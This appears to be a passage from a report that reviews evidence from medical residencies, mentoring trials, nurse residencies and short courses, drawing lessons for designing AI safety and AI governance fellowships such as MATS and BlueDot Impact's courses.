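In 2003 the body that accredits US residencies limited residents to 80 hours a week and 30 hours in one shift. Many surgeons expected the limits to produce worse doctors. By one estimate, surgical residents lost between six months and a year of clinical training.

Kelz, Niknam and colleagues (2020), in *Duty Hour Reform and the Outcomes of Patients Treated by New Surgeons*, compared surgeons who trained before and after the duty-hour reform. Surgery became safer over the period, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have made the later group look better than it was. To account for this, the researchers paired each new surgeon with an experienced one at the same hospital and matched their patients. Before the reform, 7.0% of new surgeons' patients died within 30 days, against 6.3% of experienced surgeons' patients. Afterwards, the figures were 6.2%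 and 5.9%. The gap did not widen, and its apparent narrowing could be due to chance. Relative to their experienced colleagues, new surgeons who trained under the limits used about nine more minutes of anaesthesia per operation, and their patients cost about $255 more to treat.

Results for internists are similar. *Association of residency work hour reform with long term quality and costs* (Jena, Farid and colleagues, 2019) examined 485,685 hospital admissions, using doctors in their tenth year of practice as the comparison. It found no significant change in deaths, readmissions or spending among patients of first-year internists. The estimate for deaths is uncertain by about 0.7 percentage points either way, which rules out a large loss of skill but not a small one.

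How residents spend their hours may matter more than how many they work. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies, most of them observational and many at high risk of bias. Test scores mostly stayed the same when shifts were shortened, but the number of operations residents performed fell in about half of the studies that could not be pooled. In one randomised trial, a stricter 16-hour limit led to more patient handovers between doctors and left residents less available for teaching sessions, so the shorter shifts reduced learning as well as fatigue.

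There is probably also a minimum number of weekly hours below which residents learn less. *Impact of duty hours on competency‐related knowledge acquisition among community hospital residents* cites a Japanese finding that residents who worked fewer than 60 to 65 hours a week scored lower on examinations, while working more than 65 brought no further gain. These studies examined cuts to a very long training. The clinical time that US surgeons lost was at least twice as long as the 12-week research phase at MATS, so the lack of visible harm doesn't show that 12 weeks would be enough.

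### Practising to a fixed standard

Residents traditionally train for a fixed time and reach different standards. In mastery learning, each trainee practises for as long as they need to reach the same standard. Instructors set a minimum score on a checklist of steps, test each trainee, teach and correct them on a simulator, and test them again until everyone passes.

A programme in Chicago used this method to teach 61 residents to insert a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein near the heart. All of them passed at the end of training. Forty-nine came back for later tests, and between 82% and 87% of those tested still met the standard at six and twelve months. The true share may be lower if residents who had lost confidence stayed away.

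Three of the observational studies that van der Leeuw and colleagues reviewed found better patient outcomes after simulator training with a debriefing, though other improvements in the same hospital could also explain the results. The retention figures are good for such brief training, but they cover only one short procedure with a known sequence of steps. They are also a reason to retest trainees, since a sizeable minority of those who passed on the first day no longer met the standard a year later.

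### Where trainees end up working

Many countries send medical students to rural areas in the hope that some will return as doctors, much as policy fellowships place technologists in government. Schirm, Chrusciel and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies with about 330,000 participants in *The Impact of Rural Clinical Placements on Medical Students’ Career Choices*. Those who had done a rural placement were 2.7 times as likely to practise in a rural area later.

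Most of these students volunteered for their placements, which weakens the result considerably. Suppose 10 in 100 ordinary students become rural doctors, compared with 27 in 100 who took a placement. If 20 of those 27 already planned to work in rural areas, the placement added 7 doctors, not 17. The reviewers acknowledge this problem and say nobody knows how large it is. One Australian study finds an association among students who grew up in cities as well as those from the country, so background can't be the whole explanation, but the city students who volunteered may still have been unusually keen on rural work.

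The length of a placement seems to matter. In another Australian study, placements of more than a year were associated with about a fivefold increase in the relative chance of rural work, and placements of 3 to 12 months with about a 1.4-fold increase. The study found no association for placements of less than 12 weeks. Here too, the most committed students probably chose the longest placements, and a later study found no significant effect at either of the longer durations.

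The responsibility students have during a placement may matter as well as the time they spend there. Students who had carried substantial responsibility for patients were more likely to report that their placement had strengthened their wish to work in a rural area. In one programme, interest in rural practice rose among students already drawn to it but fell among those who preferred cities. An employer may be glad when people who are poorly suited to the work leave early, but a funder who counts only alumni in the field would record each departure as a failure.

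There is less evidence on retention. In Thailand, graduates of a programme to recruit rural doctors stayed in rural practice for an average of 4.2 years, compared with 3.4 for other graduates. That gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than a funder might expect from a factor of 2.7.

### What could carry over to research and policy

The task-by-task handover is the easiest part of residency to borrow, because mentors who disagree about which research reduces risk can still agree that an analysis contains a bug or that a memo names the wrong congressional committee. But a supervisor has to watch the work as well as read the finished draft, and the hour a week that MATS guarantees leaves little time for that. Supervisors in a short fellowship could closely observe trainees on two or three tasks they will soon have to do alone.

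Mastery standards suit tasks with a checkable answer, such as finding planted errors in AI-written code, reproducing a published safety test or explaining how a bill moves through Congress. They would work badly for research taste, because experienced researchers often disagree about it. For policy work, the role-play trial is the more useful model. A fellow could rehearse a briefing to a sceptical official, get criticism and try again.

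No one can yet rank fellowships by their graduates' results, the way Asch's team ranked residencies. Complications in obstetrics are common and appear within days, but a researcher may finish two projects in a year and wait a decade to learn whether either reduced any risk. Even in medicine, such data are scarce. In MDedge's *Obstetric Residencies Ranked by Grads' Skills*, Diane Hartmann, then chair of the US council on obstetric residency education, called graduates' clinical outcomes "virtually unavailable to training programs". Research productivity was far easier to compile, and AI safety fellowships mostly report it too.

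The internists' examination is a more realistic model. A fellowship could write short cases in which the right decision is to hold back, for example by dropping a weak project or telling a minister that the evidence doesn't support a popular proposal. Experienced people would first have to agree on the answers. Fellows would take the test on arrival, at the end and again some years later. Doctors sit the second examination because their certificates depend on it. A fellowship would probably have to pay its alumni to take the later test, and those who had left the field would be the hardest to reach.

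The spending study is also relevant to choosing hosts for embedded placements. Residents who trained among doctors who ordered more tests and treatment kept doing the same after they left, whether or not it helped patients. A fellow in a congressional office or think tank will likewise pick up the working habits of its staff, including their shortcuts. Before placing anyone, a programme could ask the host for a few recent briefings and find out who checked them.

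## Mentoring: what trials and natural experiments found

A mentor usually has less responsibility and control than a senior doctor supervising a resident, who is accountable for the patient and can take over during an operation. Mentor and trainee may meet for an hour a week, and the trainee bears most of the consequences when a project goes wrong. It is reasonable to doubt that so little contact could change a career. Randomised trials have tested this among economists and in a sales call centre, and the Vietnam War led to a natural experiment with a more intensive arrangement at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

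### What a mentor can change

*Fear of Sexual Harassment Accusations*, a study of mentoring between men and women in Taiwan, cites a common division of a mentor's work into career functions, such as teaching and advocacy, and psychosocial ones, such as encouragement and friendship. A programme designer needs a finer division, because each part of the work can change different things:

| What the mentor does | For example | What it could plausibly change |
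|---|---|---|
| Teaches skill | Shows how to check whether a result depends on a few odd data points | What the trainee can later do alone |
| Corrects judgement | Argues against a project that would take a year and settle nothing | Which projects the trainee chooses, and how soon they drop a bad one |
| Opens doors | Introduces the trainee to a hiring manager | Which jobs the trainee hears about |
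| Vouches for the trainee | Writes a reference | Whether an employer takes the risk |
| Encourages | Talks the trainee through a rejected paper | Whether the trainee stays in the field |

Introductions and references can improve a programme's job figures without improving anyone's work, and where jobs are scarce, they may only change who gets them. Encouragement can keep a capable person in the field through a bad year, but it can also keep someone who would be more useful elsewhere. Most studies count publications and jobs, which all five kinds of help can influence, so readers can seldom tell from a good result which kind mattered.

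### Why mentored people look successful

Most research on mentoring compares people who have mentors with people who don't, or asks mentees what they gained. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence*, a study of women students in science, cites a meta-analysis of 166 studies. Having a mentor was weakly correlated with academic success (0.19), motivation (0.14) and dropping out (−0.11), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half the students in a group had mentors, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that about 58% of mentored students were in the better-performing half, compared with 42% of the others.

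Even that may overstate the effect of mentoring, because able people are more likely to attract mentors. Suppose a university has 100 strong students, 80 of whom will succeed, and 100 ordinary ones, 40 of whom will succeed, and that mentoring makes no difference. Professors mentor 70 of the strong students and 30 of the ordinary ones. Of the 100 students with mentors, 68 succeed, compared with 52 of the 100 without. Mentoring would therefore have a correlation of about 0.16 with success, close to the figure in the meta-analysis, even though it had no effect.

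The bias can also make mentoring look less effective than it is, for instance if a college assigns mentors to students who are already failing. An average over many kinds of mentoring may also hide some that work well, but a programme can't tell from these correlations whether its own mentoring is one of them.

Surveys of mentees have different problems. *The role of mentoring in academic career progression* surveyed doctors in a mentoring scheme run by the UK's Academy of Medical Sciences, and 147 of 227 mentees replied. Of these, 19% reported a very positive effect on their careers, 40% a fairly positive one and 35% no effect. More credited their mentor with greater confidence (59%) than with a stronger commitment to academic medicine (53%). The answers about careers are harder to trust than those about confidence, because mentees can only guess how their careers would have gone without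 the mentor.

### A lottery for economists

Random assignment deals with the problem that able people attract mentors. From 2004 to 2014 the American Economic Association used it to fill places at CeMENT, a workshop for women in junior posts at institutions where promotion depends heavily on research. The workshop had more applicants than places, so the organisers grouped eligible applicants by research area and chose participants at random from each group.

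CeMENT lasted two days. Participants met in groups of four or five with similar interests, each led by one or two senior women economists, and each group spent about an hour on every participant's draft paper or grant proposal. Panels of the senior economists also discussed publishing, grants, teaching and how tenure (a permanent academic post) is decided.

*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) followed 365 of the applicants for 4 to 14 years. The workshop raised the chance of holding a tenured or tenure-track job by 11 percentage points; 74% of the sample held one. It raised the chance of having tenure at one of the world's top 50 institutions for economics by 9.3 points, compared with an average of 12.6%. But participants were no more likely to have tenure overall, because they were 12 points less likely to have it at an unranked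 institution. The workshop seems to have kept some women in academic careers and moved others to better-ranked institutions, without yet producing more tenured professors.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 11-point gain runs from roughly zero to 22 points. Of the 163 women who lost the draw, 42 applied again and 28 eventually attended. Moving those 28 into the workshop group would have exaggerated the workshop's benefit, since people who apply twice are probably more persistent. Ginther and colleagues avoided this bias by basing their estimates on the first draw.

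Participants published about 1.6 more papers before tenure than they otherwise would have, in a sample that averaged 7.3. The estimated gain in research grants, 0.15 per person, could easily be chance. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) had reported larger early gains for the 2004 participants, with 3 extra publications and 0.4 extra grants after five years. The two analyses measure output over slightly different periods, but a funder who expanded the programme because of its first group's results would have expected too much.

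Additional publications and grants explain only part of the career gains. Adjusting for them reduced the estimated effect on tenure by about a third at top-50 institutions and by almost half at top-30 institutions. The rest may come from contacts, role models and knowing how tenure decisions work, though paper counts are a crude measure of quality. Ginther and colleagues know of many participants who stayed in touch for years, so the treatment probably lasted longer than two days.

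CeMENT tested whether mentoring helps people who already have a research job, so it could not show whether mentoring helps outsiders get one, which is what most AI safety fellows need. Because top departments grant tenure to a limited number of people, some of the participants' gains may have come at the expense of economists outside the trial.

### Volunteers and everyone else

All the women in CeMENT had asked for help. *Treatment and Selection Effects of Formal Workplace Mentorship Programs* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in a sales call centre that tested what happens when an employer gives mentors to people who didn't ask. In one arm, the researchers randomly gave some new hires a mentor, whether or not they wanted one. In the other, new hires first chose whether to take part, and the researchers randomly gave mentors to some of those who opted in.

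Where participation was compulsory, mentored workers brought in 18% more revenue than unmentored ones over their first six months. Among volunteers, having a mentor made almost no difference. The published version of the study, *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?*, attributes much of the gap to the fact that the least productive workers, who had the most to gain, did not volunteer.

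Self-selection can therefore make mentoring look either more or less effective than it is. A survey that compares volunteers with everyone else overstates the benefit if the volunteers were better to begin with. A trial run only among volunteers avoids this bias, but it can miss a large benefit for the people who stayed out. *Should Workplace Programs be Voluntary or Mandatory?* (Sandvik and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a pilot run on volunteers may hide large potential gains.

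Call-centre sales are quite different from research. Revenue comes in daily, and a newcomer can probably copy an experienced seller's methods by the next shift. A fellowship also selects its trainees from a large pool, so its weakest fellow may have little in common with a struggling new salesperson. The CeMENT volunteers did benefit, perhaps because they had less access to informal advice than a confident new hire who can ask at the next desk. The lesson that trainees who most need help may be slow to ask for it probably still applies to research, so optional office hours are a poor substitute for a scheduled meeting.

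### The "Yellow Berets"

Neither trial tested anything close to a full-time research fellowship. The nearest equivalent with decades of follow-up is the NIH's Associate Training Program, which brought young doctors to the NIH campus for two or three years of research under its scientists. During the Vietnam War, a place there counted as military service, and applications rose sharply. One participant, Anthony Fauci, later ran the NIH's infectious disease institute and recalled that without the programme he would probably have been practising medicine in New York.

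The draft is useful to researchers because it led many doctors with no particular interest in research to apply. Historians could already identify those who attended, but they thought the records of unsuccessful applicants had been destroyed until an NIH archivist found boxes of their index cards in 2015. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) used the cards to trace 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not.

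From the start, attendees were more likely than rejected applicants to have published, to hold a doctorate or to come from a leading medical school. The researchers therefore gave more weight to attendees who resembled the rejected applicants, and to rejected applicants who resembled the attendees, until the groups matched on these characteristics.

Before this adjustment, 69% of attendees and 46% of the others went into research jobs after training. The adjustment narrowed this gap from 23 percentage points to about 17. The paper's summary describes participants as "twice as likely" to choose research, but that refers to odds, which roughly double when, for example, a probability rises from 50% to 68%. Attendees published about 64% more papers over their careers after adjustment, compared with 109% more before it. For most measures of research output, adjusting for visible differences removed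 between a quarter and a half of the apparent effect. A fellowship that compares its alumni with rejected applicants without such an adjustment will probably overstate its effect by a similar amount or more.

Some of the remaining difference may be due to selection on traits that the records don't show. Attendees had applied to an average of 3.9 NIH institutes, against 2.9 for the others, which may reflect stronger motivation. Azoulay and colleagues answer that interviewers could not predict who would become a good scientist, and that the effect was at least as large among applicants who had published nothing. They also point out that the programme was known for research that moved between patients and the laboratory, and that its alumni did more work of this type for the rest of their careers. An interviewer is unlikely to have spotted a talent for such research in a medical student.

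This persistence seems to contradict the evidence from residency, whose effect on doctors' spending faded over 10 to 15 years. The workplace may explain the difference. Alumni of the programme filled senior posts in American medical schools, so many of them kept working with colleagues who had the same training. Academics are also freer than most doctors to choose how they work. Posts were available too, because the number of medical school faculty in the United States more than doubled between 1975 and 2005. The same training might have produced fewer researchers in a field with few posts.

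The study also provides rare evidence on whether trainees become good supervisors. On average, attendees later trained 0.76 researchers who won a major NIH grant, compared with 0.21 for non-attendees. These figures are unadjusted, but a substantial difference remained after adjustment. Early supervision may therefore also benefit the people whom trainees go on to supervise, and a fellowship will miss this benefit if it stops tracking alumni after their first job.

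It is unclear how much of this was due to mentors, because attendees also had talented colleagues, evening courses in basic science and the prestige of the NIH. Many rejected applicants received research training elsewhere, and attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall. The study therefore compares the NIH with ordinary research training and can't show what happens to people without a mentor. Attendees who stayed three years published 106% more than non-attendees, and those who stayed two published 49% more, but the NIH may have kept the most promising people for the third year.

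The programme's emphasis on independence is easy to copy. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked there, wanted trainees to choose their own problems rather than be "servants" in their supervisor's research. Attendees were more likely than the others to later publish papers that were cited more than anything they had written in training. This fits Anfinsen's view but doesn't prove that independence was the cause. Much of the rest of the programme would be harder to reproduce in a summer, since even two years is about eight times as long as the MATS research phase.

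### Training the mentors

Good mentors are scarce, and most learned by mentoring. Several medical schools have tried to teach mentoring, usually with a course called *Entering Mentoring*. Participants discuss cases and practise communicating, agreeing on expectations, checking what a trainee understands, handling differences in background, encouraging independence and supporting the trainee's career.

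Christine Pfund and colleagues tested an eight-hour mentor training course in a randomised trial at 16 institutions in 2010 and 2011. Mentors who took it rated their own skills significantly higher afterwards. In *A randomized controlled pilot study of the University of Minnesota mentoring excellence training academy* (2019), Weber-Main, Shanedling and colleagues tested a shorter course, with an online module of one to two hours and five hours of workshops. They randomly assigned 59 mentors to the course or a two-page tip sheet. Three months later, mentors' ratings of their own skills had risen by 0.85 points on a five-point scale in the course group and 0.17 points in the tip-sheet group. Eighteen of 25 mentors in the course group reported changing how they mentored, compared with 7 of 24 in the tip-sheet group.

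The gains may partly reflect that mentors who had just spent six hours on the value of agreed expectations knew what a skilled mentor is supposed to report. Participants also knew which group they were in. The groups did not differ significantly on the item about communicating effectively with mentees. The Minnesota pilot did not survey the mentees.

The longest follow-up comes from a two-day workshop for HIV researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Johnson, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *A mentor training workshop focused on fostering diversity engenders lasting impact on mentoring techniques*, surveyed 226 people who had attended between 2012 and January 2020, and 180 replied. They still rated their own skill higher than before the workshop in all six areas, although their ratings had slipped in two, agreeing on expectations and addressing diversity. A third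 had since won a mentoring award. Unlike self-ratings, awards reflect other people's opinions, but the study had no comparison group, and people who sign up for a mentoring workshop may be more likely than their colleagues to win one anyway.

Northwestern University's medical school asked mentors how often they did particular things, which is more informative than asking how skilled they felt. Cameron, Carnethon and colleagues (2025), in *Development and assessment of a Mentor Training Workshop Series and Certificate Program*, report that the share of mentors who usually or always asked trainees for a meeting agenda rose from 32% before the course to 61% afterwards. Use of written career plans also rose. The results cover only the 46 people who completed the certificate, out of 345 who attended a workshop, and those 46 were presumably the keenest. Still, a fellowship could easily check mentors'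 answers about agendas by asking trainees whether last week's meeting had one.

Almost all the evidence for mentor training comes from mentors' assessments of themselves. None of it shows that trainees did better work or had longer careers as a result. Still, a six-hour course is short enough to be worth trying, especially for recent fellows who are about to mentor for the first time. If more mentors volunteer than the course can take, a programme could assign places by lottery, then compare what trainees report and produce under mentors who got a place and mentors who didn't.

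### Arranging the mentoring

The trials mostly compare mentoring with no mentoring, so evidence on how to arrange it comes from surveys and interviews. Arrangements vary a good deal. *Mentorship in endocrinology training* found that 70% of mentored trainees in the United States had chosen their own mentor, compared with 23% in Europe. Two thirds of the Europeans met their mentor at least weekly, compared with a third of the Americans. These figures don't show which arrangement works better.

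The most useful account of how mentoring works in practice comes from a two-year US programme for cancer researchers. Jacob, Gacad and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 of its 55 fellows for *The "secret sauce" for a mentored training program*, choosing people whose skills or professional networks had grown most and least. The programme assigned mentors by research topic. Fellows generally found it useful to agree on expectations at the start, and one thought this especially important because the assigned mentor was a stranger.

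Sandvik's trial supports giving every trainee a mentor, but it did not test who should choose the pairs. At the NIH, applicants visited the campus to find a laboratory and a mentor, so both sides had some say. A reasonable compromise is to have trainees rank several mentors in their area and let the programme make the final match. If trainees choose freely, well-known mentors will fill up first, and a less confident trainee may end up with whoever is left.

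The cancer fellows had a call of at least an hour each month, alone or with the mentor's other fellows, and spent five days together each summer. They valued the fixed dates because they had to have something to show by then. But they already held doctorates and had mentors at their home institutions, and their fellowship lasted two years. In a 12-week fellowship, monthly calls would mean only three conversations. Weekly meetings are a sensible minimum for a program that short, with more frequent contact while a beginner is designing the first experiment or drafting the first memo, when a mistake can waste the most time. If the trainee sends a draft, a result or a specific question the day before each meeting, the mentor has something to correct.

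Having several mentors is common and popular. *Challenges and Strategies of Successful Mentoring* reports that half of the scholars finishing one programme for researchers at minority-serving institutions had a team with a primary mentor, and 77% agreed that having more than one mentor had helped their professional development. Their satisfaction doesn't show that a team produces better researchers than a single mentor does.

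The main reason to give a trainee a second person to work with is that a mentor does several different things. Trainees have good reason to hide confusion from the person who will write their reference. Admitting that a project is failing is even harder when that person must also endorse an extension, as at MATS. Someone with no part in that decision, such as a research manager, can hear about problems earlier. A second researcher can also catch errors of judgement that the first mentor and the trainee share. One mentor should still be clearly responsible for reading the work, or each may assume that another has done it. The number of trainees that mentor can take on depends partly on staffing.

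None of these studies tested a way to detect a failing match early. In the British survey, a third of mentees reported no effect on their careers, and none reported a negative one. This suggests that bad matches may mostly be uneventful, with cancelled meetings, late comments and a trainee too polite to complain, so a programme that waits for complaints would miss them.

It could instead ask the mentor and the trainee separately, by the end of the third week, when they last met, what the mentor had read and what the trainee had changed as a result. If their answers disagree, or the trainee has changed nothing, a staff member should talk to both. The cancer programme's mentors compared their difficulties in quarterly calls, which suits a two-year fellowship but would be too late for a 12-week one. Trainees will also be more candid if the programme tells them at the start that they can change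 mentors without giving a reason, and keeps a mentor or two in reserve to make that possible.

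## Training in cohorts: what a group and a fixed curriculum add

A MATS fellow can count on about 12 hours with a mentor over twelve weeks. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course also includes 12 hours of live discussion with an expert, but about nine people share them. Groups therefore let scarce experts teach more people, and they may also help trainees in ways that one-to-one mentoring can't. But cohort programmes nearly always combine the group with something else, such as a syllabus, a supervisor or a new job, so when their graduates do well, it is hard to tell whether the group contributed much.

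### What a group could add

Five benefits are plausible, and each needs different evidence:

| Possible benefit | How a cohort might provide it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base of knowledge | Everyone covers the same material, whatever their mentor happens to know | Better scores on a later test than people who got only the reading list |
| Comparison with peers | Trainees see other people's work at the same stage | Trainees' ratings of their own work move closer to an outside marker's |
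| Future collaborators | People meet others who want to do the same work | More joint projects within an intake than between neighbouring intakes |
| Lower cost per person | One teacher serves several people | A lower total cost for each person who reaches a set standard |
| Common signal to employers | Employers know what a graduate has covered | Employers prefer applications that list the course, and its graduates do the job better |

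People who took the same course six months apart make a useful comparison because they have similar interests and the same line on their résumés, but never met in class. That line can help someone get a job without improving their work, so a test of its effect needs to measure both.

Fellowship alumni value their peers. *IFN 2026 Impact Study* (Davidovich and Washington, 2026) gathered surveys and interviews from 1,630 alumni and community partners of leadership fellowships. Alumni mentioned learning from peers in 52% of passages about changes in their own lives or careers, and mentoring or coaching in 11%. But when asked what had helped them past obstacles, fewer than 5% mentioned peer learning, while 70% mentioned professional opportunities. Davidovich and Washington caution that such counts don't test causation. The counts also seem to depend a good deal on how an interviewer phrases the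 question.

### Nurse residencies

Many hospitals put newly qualified nurses through a residency, a structured programme that often lasts about a year. The nurses typically start together, attend classes and work on the wards with an experienced nurse, called a preceptor. Because they are already licensed, hospitals can hire them without a residency, so researchers can compare nurses who had one with nurses who didn't, which is impossible for doctors.

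Hospitals run residencies largely to stop new nurses from leaving, so the outcome they record most often is retention, which usually means staying at the same hospital. A nurse who moves to another hospital counts as a loss, although a funder who wanted more nurses would not count it as one.

*The Effect of Mentoring Programmes on Newly Graduated Nurses' Retention and Turnover* (Södergård, Juntunen and colleagues, 2025) brings together 13 earlier reviews of residencies and similar programmes. Between 72% and 100% of new nurses were still in post after one year, and between 70% and 98% after two. The reviews overlap moderately, with 172 separate studies appearing 335 times in all, so their findings are not independent. Södergård and colleagues could not tell which kind of programme worked best, and they consider the long-term effect unclear.

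The most striking figures compare a hospital before and after it introduced a programme. In one of the reviews, first-year turnover fell from 27% to 7%, and turnover by the end of the second year fell from 49% to 20%. Turnover had reached 40% after five years, but there is no five-year figure from before the programme to compare it with.

A stricter review, *The effectiveness of nurse residency programs on new graduate nurses' retention* (Mohamed and Al-Hmaimat, 2024), included only five studies, all of which used convenience samples. In the largest, a group of five hospitals kept 96.5% of 232 nurses who went through its residency, compared with 86% of 791 it had hired earlier.

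Pay, workloads and the local job market may have changed between the two groups. Hospitals also tend to start a programme after a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. In another of the five studies, retention among residents at one hospital rose from 77% for the 2016 intakes to 90% for the 2017 intakes without a new programme, a bigger change than the 10.5-point gain at the five hospitals.

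Comparing hospitals has a different weakness. One review compared two-year retention of 79% to 91% among nurses in residencies with a national average of 52%. But hospitals that can afford a residency may also pay better and have more staff on each shift, and nurses might stay for those reasons.

Random assignment would deal with both problems, but only one of the 53 studies in another review used it. Spector, Blegen and colleagues (2015), in *Transition to Practice Study in Hospital Settings*, recruited 105 hospitals in three US states and randomly chose 44 to adopt a new programme. The other 61 kept whatever they already did for new nurses. The new programme gave nurses about 20 hours of online modules and six months with a trained preceptor, followed by six months of looser support.

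After a year, 15% of new nurses at hospitals with the new programme had left voluntarily, compared with 16.7% at the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Nurses in the new programme rated themselves higher on three of four specific skills, but they also reported more errors. That may not mean worse care, because lessons on safety could make nurses quicker to notice and admit mistakes.

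Many of the comparison hospitals already had good programmes, so the researchers later divided them by how well structured their programmes were. Turnover was 12% at hospitals with a well-structured programme and nearly 25% at the others. Spector and colleagues conclude that structured programmes work, but the study's random assignment can't support that, because it didn't determine which hospitals had good programmes. Hospitals with structured programmes were also more likely to be attached to universities and to hold a national award for nursing quality.

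This trial is also weak evidence about training in groups, because nurses took the modules online and seven of the hospitals hired only one new nurse during the study period. It mainly tested a fixed curriculum with a preceptor, and adding this to what a hospital already did made little difference to whether nurses stayed.

There is less evidence on skill. *Clinical education programs for new graduate nurses*, a 2026 review, describes a South Korean study of 167 new nurses in which residents scored 109.7 on a clinical competence test and a comparison group scored 102.6. The nurses were not randomly assigned to the groups or tested at the start, so the residents may already have been more competent.

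### Field epidemiology: a cohort attached to a job

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has trained outbreak investigators through its Epidemic Intelligence Service since 1951. Each new class, mostly doctors, scientists, veterinarians and nurses, takes a short introductory course together. Its members then spend two years in separate posts at the CDC or in state and local health departments, investigating outbreaks under experienced epidemiologists. They meet again at an annual conference to present their investigations.

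Dozens of countries have built similar programmes, many with the CDC's help. The full-length version lasts two years, and trainees spend roughly a quarter of that time in class and the rest on the job. The CDC has reported that about four in five graduates continue to work in public health in their own countries.

That rate is high, but many of the trainees already worked for a health ministry and went back to it afterwards, and some owe the ministry a period of service. A fairer comparison would follow colleagues from the same ministry who applied but did not get a place.

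The arrangement is still worth copying. The class gives trainees a common method and people to call when they are stuck, while an on-site supervisor corrects their daily work. Health departments also get two years of useful service, so what graduates do later does not have to justify the programme's whole cost. An AI governance programme could similarly bring fellows together for a few weeks, send them to different offices, and call them back regularly to present a piece of work.

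### A five-day institute with mentors

Research training can't always offer a shared workplace. MT-DIRC, a two-year US programme, trained cancer researchers who wanted to study how proven methods of prevention and treatment get into everyday use. It relied on two five-day summer institutes to bring them together. At each institute, they attended lectures, presented their projects to small groups and met their mentors daily. They also had monthly calls with a mentor, occasional webinars and $1,000 for pilot work.

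Padek, Mir and colleagues (2018), in *Training scholars in dissemination and implementation research for cancer prevention and control*, asked 26 fellows from the first two intakes to rate themselves on 43 skills. They did so before the first institute and again 6 and 18 months after it, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Level of skill | Before | After 6 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2.98 | 3.84 | 4.23 |
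| Intermediate | 2.55 | 3.41 | 3.76 |
| Advanced | 2.04 | 3.04 | 3.25 |

Most of the improvement came in the first six months. For advanced skills, the later rise was small enough to be chance.

These figures show that fellows felt more capable and that the feeling lasted, but not how much the programme contributed. Researchers who have chosen to move into a new field would learn something in 18 months anyway. Self-ratings can also understate progress, because beginners who first rated themselves too highly may lower their ratings as they discover how much there is to know. Padek and colleagues wanted to give an objective test but knew of no validated one.

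The design also cannot separate the effect of the institute from that of the mentoring, because every fellow had both. The 18-month survey came about six months after the second institute, so it did not measure how much fellows retain from a single five-day course after a year.

Evaluators of a related programme for mental health researchers had a better way to identify collaborators. According to Padek and colleagues, they mapped who worked with whom and found that mentoring ties were associated with more joint research, grant applications and papers two years later. An AI safety course could map the same ties within each intake and between neighbouring ones.

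### What remains after a short course

Skills fade when people don't use them. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on skill loss. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, which would put a typical trainee below about 92% of the group's original scores. People lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones. Few graduates of a real course stop using a skill altogether, so most would probably lose less than this.

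Even when practice does follow a short course, the course may give no lasting advantage. In 2017, David Feldon and colleagues compared 294 doctoral students in the life sciences at 53 US institutions, some of whom had attended a bootcamp or summer course of up to several weeks around the start of their studies. By the end of the second year, those who had attended showed no detectable advantage in research skills, publications or integration into their academic community. The students had not been randomly assigned, so the comparison could hide a benefit if those who felt less prepared were more likely to attend. Two years of doctoral work may also have taught everyone what the bootcamp had taught a few of them early.

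Much of the skill learned in a short course fades without practice afterwards, and people who skipped the course may catch up if they practice enough. The course's lasting value may therefore lie mainly in getting people into practice sooner, or in bringing in people who would not otherwise have started.

### BlueDot Impact's courses

BlueDot Impact's technical course takes 30 hours, and its *Frontier AI Governance* course takes 40. Both consist of six units, each with several hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour video discussion. With nine people on the call, each can speak for about 13 minutes. That is enough time to expose a misunderstanding, but not to learn to run an experiment or write a good policy memo. BlueDot Impact tells applicants that the governance course includes no full-time research placement.

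Many participants do not finish. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that 67% attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, up from 36% in the previous course. BlueDot Impact rated 56% of the submitted projects as high quality, so perhaps 28% of participants completed a high-quality project. AI Safety Collab, which runs a similar eight-week course through local groups, advertises a 63% completion rate. The two organisations may not count completion in the same way, so these figures don't show which has the higher completion rate.

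Dropouts are a problem for everyone who remains in a group, because a discussion planned for nine people doesn't work with three. BlueDot Impact now tracks attendance and disbands groups when too few people turn up, so that keen participants can join a livelier group.

BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". This figure excludes people who dropped out, and whoever counts the roles has a lot of discretion over which ones are "impactful".

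BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* is more informative. BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 applicants and judged from their applications that 18 already worked in AI safety. About two years later, it searched for all 342 online, surveyed alumni, and found that 123 (36%) were working roughly full-time on AI safety.

Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot Impact argues only that the course helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

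The course cost about £440 a student, or about £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Even if half of the 20 would have entered the field without the course, the cost would be £15,000 for each person added, which is cheap compared with a researcher's annual salary.

The figure of 20 is a judgement, though, and could be too high or too low. Someone with no career plans in January 2022 might well have made some by the end of that year, when ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI. But some of the 85 might have wanted to work in AI safety and never managed it without the course.

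The obvious comparison group is the 108 applicants who did not get a place, but BlueDot Impact did not include them in the study. It had their CVs and career plans, and could have searched for them online as it did for its alumni. They were probably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would need the kind of adjustment that researchers made for the NIH's rejected applicants. Even so, the 36% would be much less impressive if 25% of BlueDot's rejected applicants had reached the field by 2024 than if only 5% had.

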